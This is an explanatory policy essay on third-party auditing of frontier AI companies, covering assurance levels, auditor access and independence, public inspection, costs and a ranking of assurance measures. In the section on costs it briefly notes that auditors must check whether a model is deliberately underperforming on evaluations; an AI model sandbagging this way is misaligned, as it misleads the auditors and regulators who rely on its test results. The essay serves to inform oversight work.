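An auditor who reads procedures and one who attacks a model for three months can both call their work an independent assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such assessments. The paper's own cost estimates are very uncertain.

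| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with some safety filters switched off; a few internal documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models |
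| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; decision and incident records; staff from several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rule | Problems in places the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, system and decision, with continuous monitoring | The company hasn't hidden any large training run | Extremely sophisticated deception |
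| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, computing hardware and facilities, including at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Completely new ways of cheating |

Alder's arrangement would be close to level 2 because its evaluators see training logs and incident records. Birch's consultants never work directly with a model, so their work wouldn't reach level 1.

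An audit's level measures how confident the auditor can be in the findings, not how safe the company is. After a level 3 audit, an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. If companies start advertising that they have "completed a level 2 audit", customers will need to ask what the auditor found.

Brundage and colleagues also explain how an accurate audit can mislead people about a whole company. An auditor might examine the flagship product while a riskier model runs internally. The company might loosen a filter after the audit, or protect its public product well but store the model weights insecurely. Auditors at Rana Plaza similarly checked working conditions in a building that was about to collapse.

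The researchers want every audit conclusion to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Some conclusions could become misleading within days. A claim that "auditors confirmed our safeguards in March" would then need a clause such as "and we haven't changed the filters since".

Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test or assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. But the paper's scheme lets customers question auditors as well as companies, because they can ask any auditor which row of the table describes the work it did.

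### How much access have outside reviewers had?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers gave outsiders more access, they usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and the developers could influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the reviewers published.

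Outsiders can check some claims using public documents alone, as the Midas Project did in its complaints about OpenAI, but they can't see risk estimates that a company keeps private.

An outsider who can query a model can check more, as SecureBio did with its harder virology test. But the test results didn't show how OpenAI had decided that o3 was safe to release.

For that decision, a reviewer would need internal records and staff interviews, and perhaps access to parts of the model that the company wants to keep secret. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested its system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using hardware that isolates an evaluation from both parties, so the evaluator can keep its test questions private and the developer can keep its model private. According to Brundage and colleagues, the partners have so far tried this only on small systems that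 aren't in commercial use.

Developers could make claims about outside testing much more useful by publishing the access terms, which would rarely reveal anything about the model itself.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The White House accord leaves these choices to each company. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the commitment with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity", as Alder and Birch have done.

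Desai's objection is right, though her firm, Schellman, sells such assessments, and Schellman Compliance issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent quality reviews. An assessor who helped design a company's controls would have trouble judging them objectively. She also observes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

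These requirements are sensible, but the Gujarat experiment suggests they won't be enough. The auditors there already had qualifications and certificates, yet they passed most of the readings that should have failed. Their independence depended much more on who chose them, who paid them, and whether anyone repeated their work.

Brundage and colleagues go further than Desai on this. They recommend standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditing firms. From level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of public companies in the United States.

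The accord's signatories could adopt Gujarat's approach without waiting for a law, by paying into a common fund and letting a neutral body assign auditors at random from an approved list. Random assignment would be harder with six companies than with 473 plants, since there may be few qualified auditors and some will already work for a signatory. A company could also have good reason to object to an auditor who has just worked for its main competitor, but it could do so without getting to choose the replacement.

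Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the December deadlines with the companies. The task force could ask each company to publish its auditor's name, fee and access, and any other business the two have together. This would be a much smaller step than a common fund, and customers could still see the difference between Alder and Birch.

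### When a government does the checking

A government inspector doesn't depend on a company for repeat business. California's SB 53 relies on public bodies to check what companies disclose. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi and others treat how much detail safety frameworks must include as one of the main decisions the state still has to make.

That detail matters for verification because even an inspector with access to all of Birch's records couldn't show that Birch had broken a promise to "consider" testing "where appropriate".

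The outside audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will bring scrutiny to some companies that currently publish very little, but a legal duty doesn't make an audit truthful, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office can ask developers for information and access to their models, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on an auditor the developer hired.

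Public inspection can also fail. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors partly because government inspections weren't enforcing the pollution limits. The experiment succeeded by having private auditors take the regular measurements, independent colleges recheck them, and a regulator with real powers receive the results. AI regulators could divide the work the same way, which would let a small public staff concentrate on rechecks and on companies with worrying results.

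### What checking would cost

The most obvious shortage is of people. One of the Carnegie report's writers now works at Anthropic, another at the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser now works at OpenAI. All three worked on the report before moving. The moves weren't improper, but they are a small illustration of how few people companies, governments and auditors have to share. Waiting periods between jobs would make auditors more independent but would also worsen the shortage.

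Auditors could leak secrets or carry them from one developer to another. Companies considering a merger already manage similar risks by giving a separate team access to confidential files in a controlled environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting such methods. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse all outside checks on how well a company protects a model's weights, though it is a good reason to limit who sees them.

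Cost matters much more for small developers. A company at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would spend about 0.2% of a year's revenue on a $1 million audit. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend 3–6% on even a level 1 audit. Desai warns that smaller firms could drop out if assurance becomes too expensive, and wants the requirements to match the risks.

Cheap audits for everyone would be a bad solution. Factories in Gujarat could buy an audit report for as little as $200, far less than it cost to collect the samples. A start-up that builds a scheduling assistant on another company's model could instead state which tests it ran and say that nobody outside the company has checked them. Regulators could save the expensive audits for developers whose models might cause severe harm.

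Some checks would be unreliable no matter how much was spent on them. A level 1 audit can miss dangerous abilities that appear only when a skilled tester knows how to bring them out, and level 2 auditors still have to investigate whether a model is deliberately underperforming. In January, Brundage and colleagues judged that levels 3 and 4 weren't yet feasible, and guessed that they might be in 2027 if serious investment began soon. If a law required level 3 audits before anyone could do them, companies would still find someone to sign the reports. A modest conclusion that the evidence supports would be more useful than an ambitious one that the auditor can't defend.

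### Which measures would separate companies best?

The table ranks the main measures by how much more often a strong company could pass them than a weak one could. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has measured these likelihood ratios for AI developers.

| Rank | Measure | How well it would separate strong from weak | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A level 2 audit by an assessor the company doesn't choose or pay directly, with random rechecks and published findings | Very well | The best evidence comes from pollution audits |
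| 2 | A level 2 audit by an assessor the company chooses, with published access terms and findings | Well | The assessor wants to work for the company again |
| 3 | Inspection by a public body with a right to records and models | Well, if it uses the right | Too few experts, and promises too vague to check |
| 4 | A level 1 audit with published findings | Moderately well, for the model it covers | Little information about the rest of the company |
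| 5 | An accredited assessor with no declared conflicts, but no minimum access | Slightly | The assessor may examine very little |
| 6 | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Slightly | It covers procedures, not how safe the models are |
| 7 | A statement that the company has hired an auditor | Hardly at all | A signed contract is enough |

The order depends heavily on whether the audit's findings are published. A thorough audit with secret findings could still improve Birch's safety, because its board would learn about problems, but it wouldn't help customers, who would see only that Alder and Birch had both been audited. An auditor with a reason to sell vague certificates, like the one in Lizzeri's model, would be content to keep the findings secret.

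The second and third measures could easily go in the opposite order. A private auditor can start as soon as a company agrees, while a public inspector can demand to see what the company would rather hide. If the claim is about ordinary testing practice, customers would probably learn more from the published private audit. If the main worry is that a company is concealing an incident, the inspector's legal powers matter more than the auditor's months of cooperation with the company.

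The accord requires only the measure in the last row by 31 December. A signatory that has already hired a capable auditor could move up to the second row by giving the auditor level 2 access and agreeing to publish the terms and the findings.
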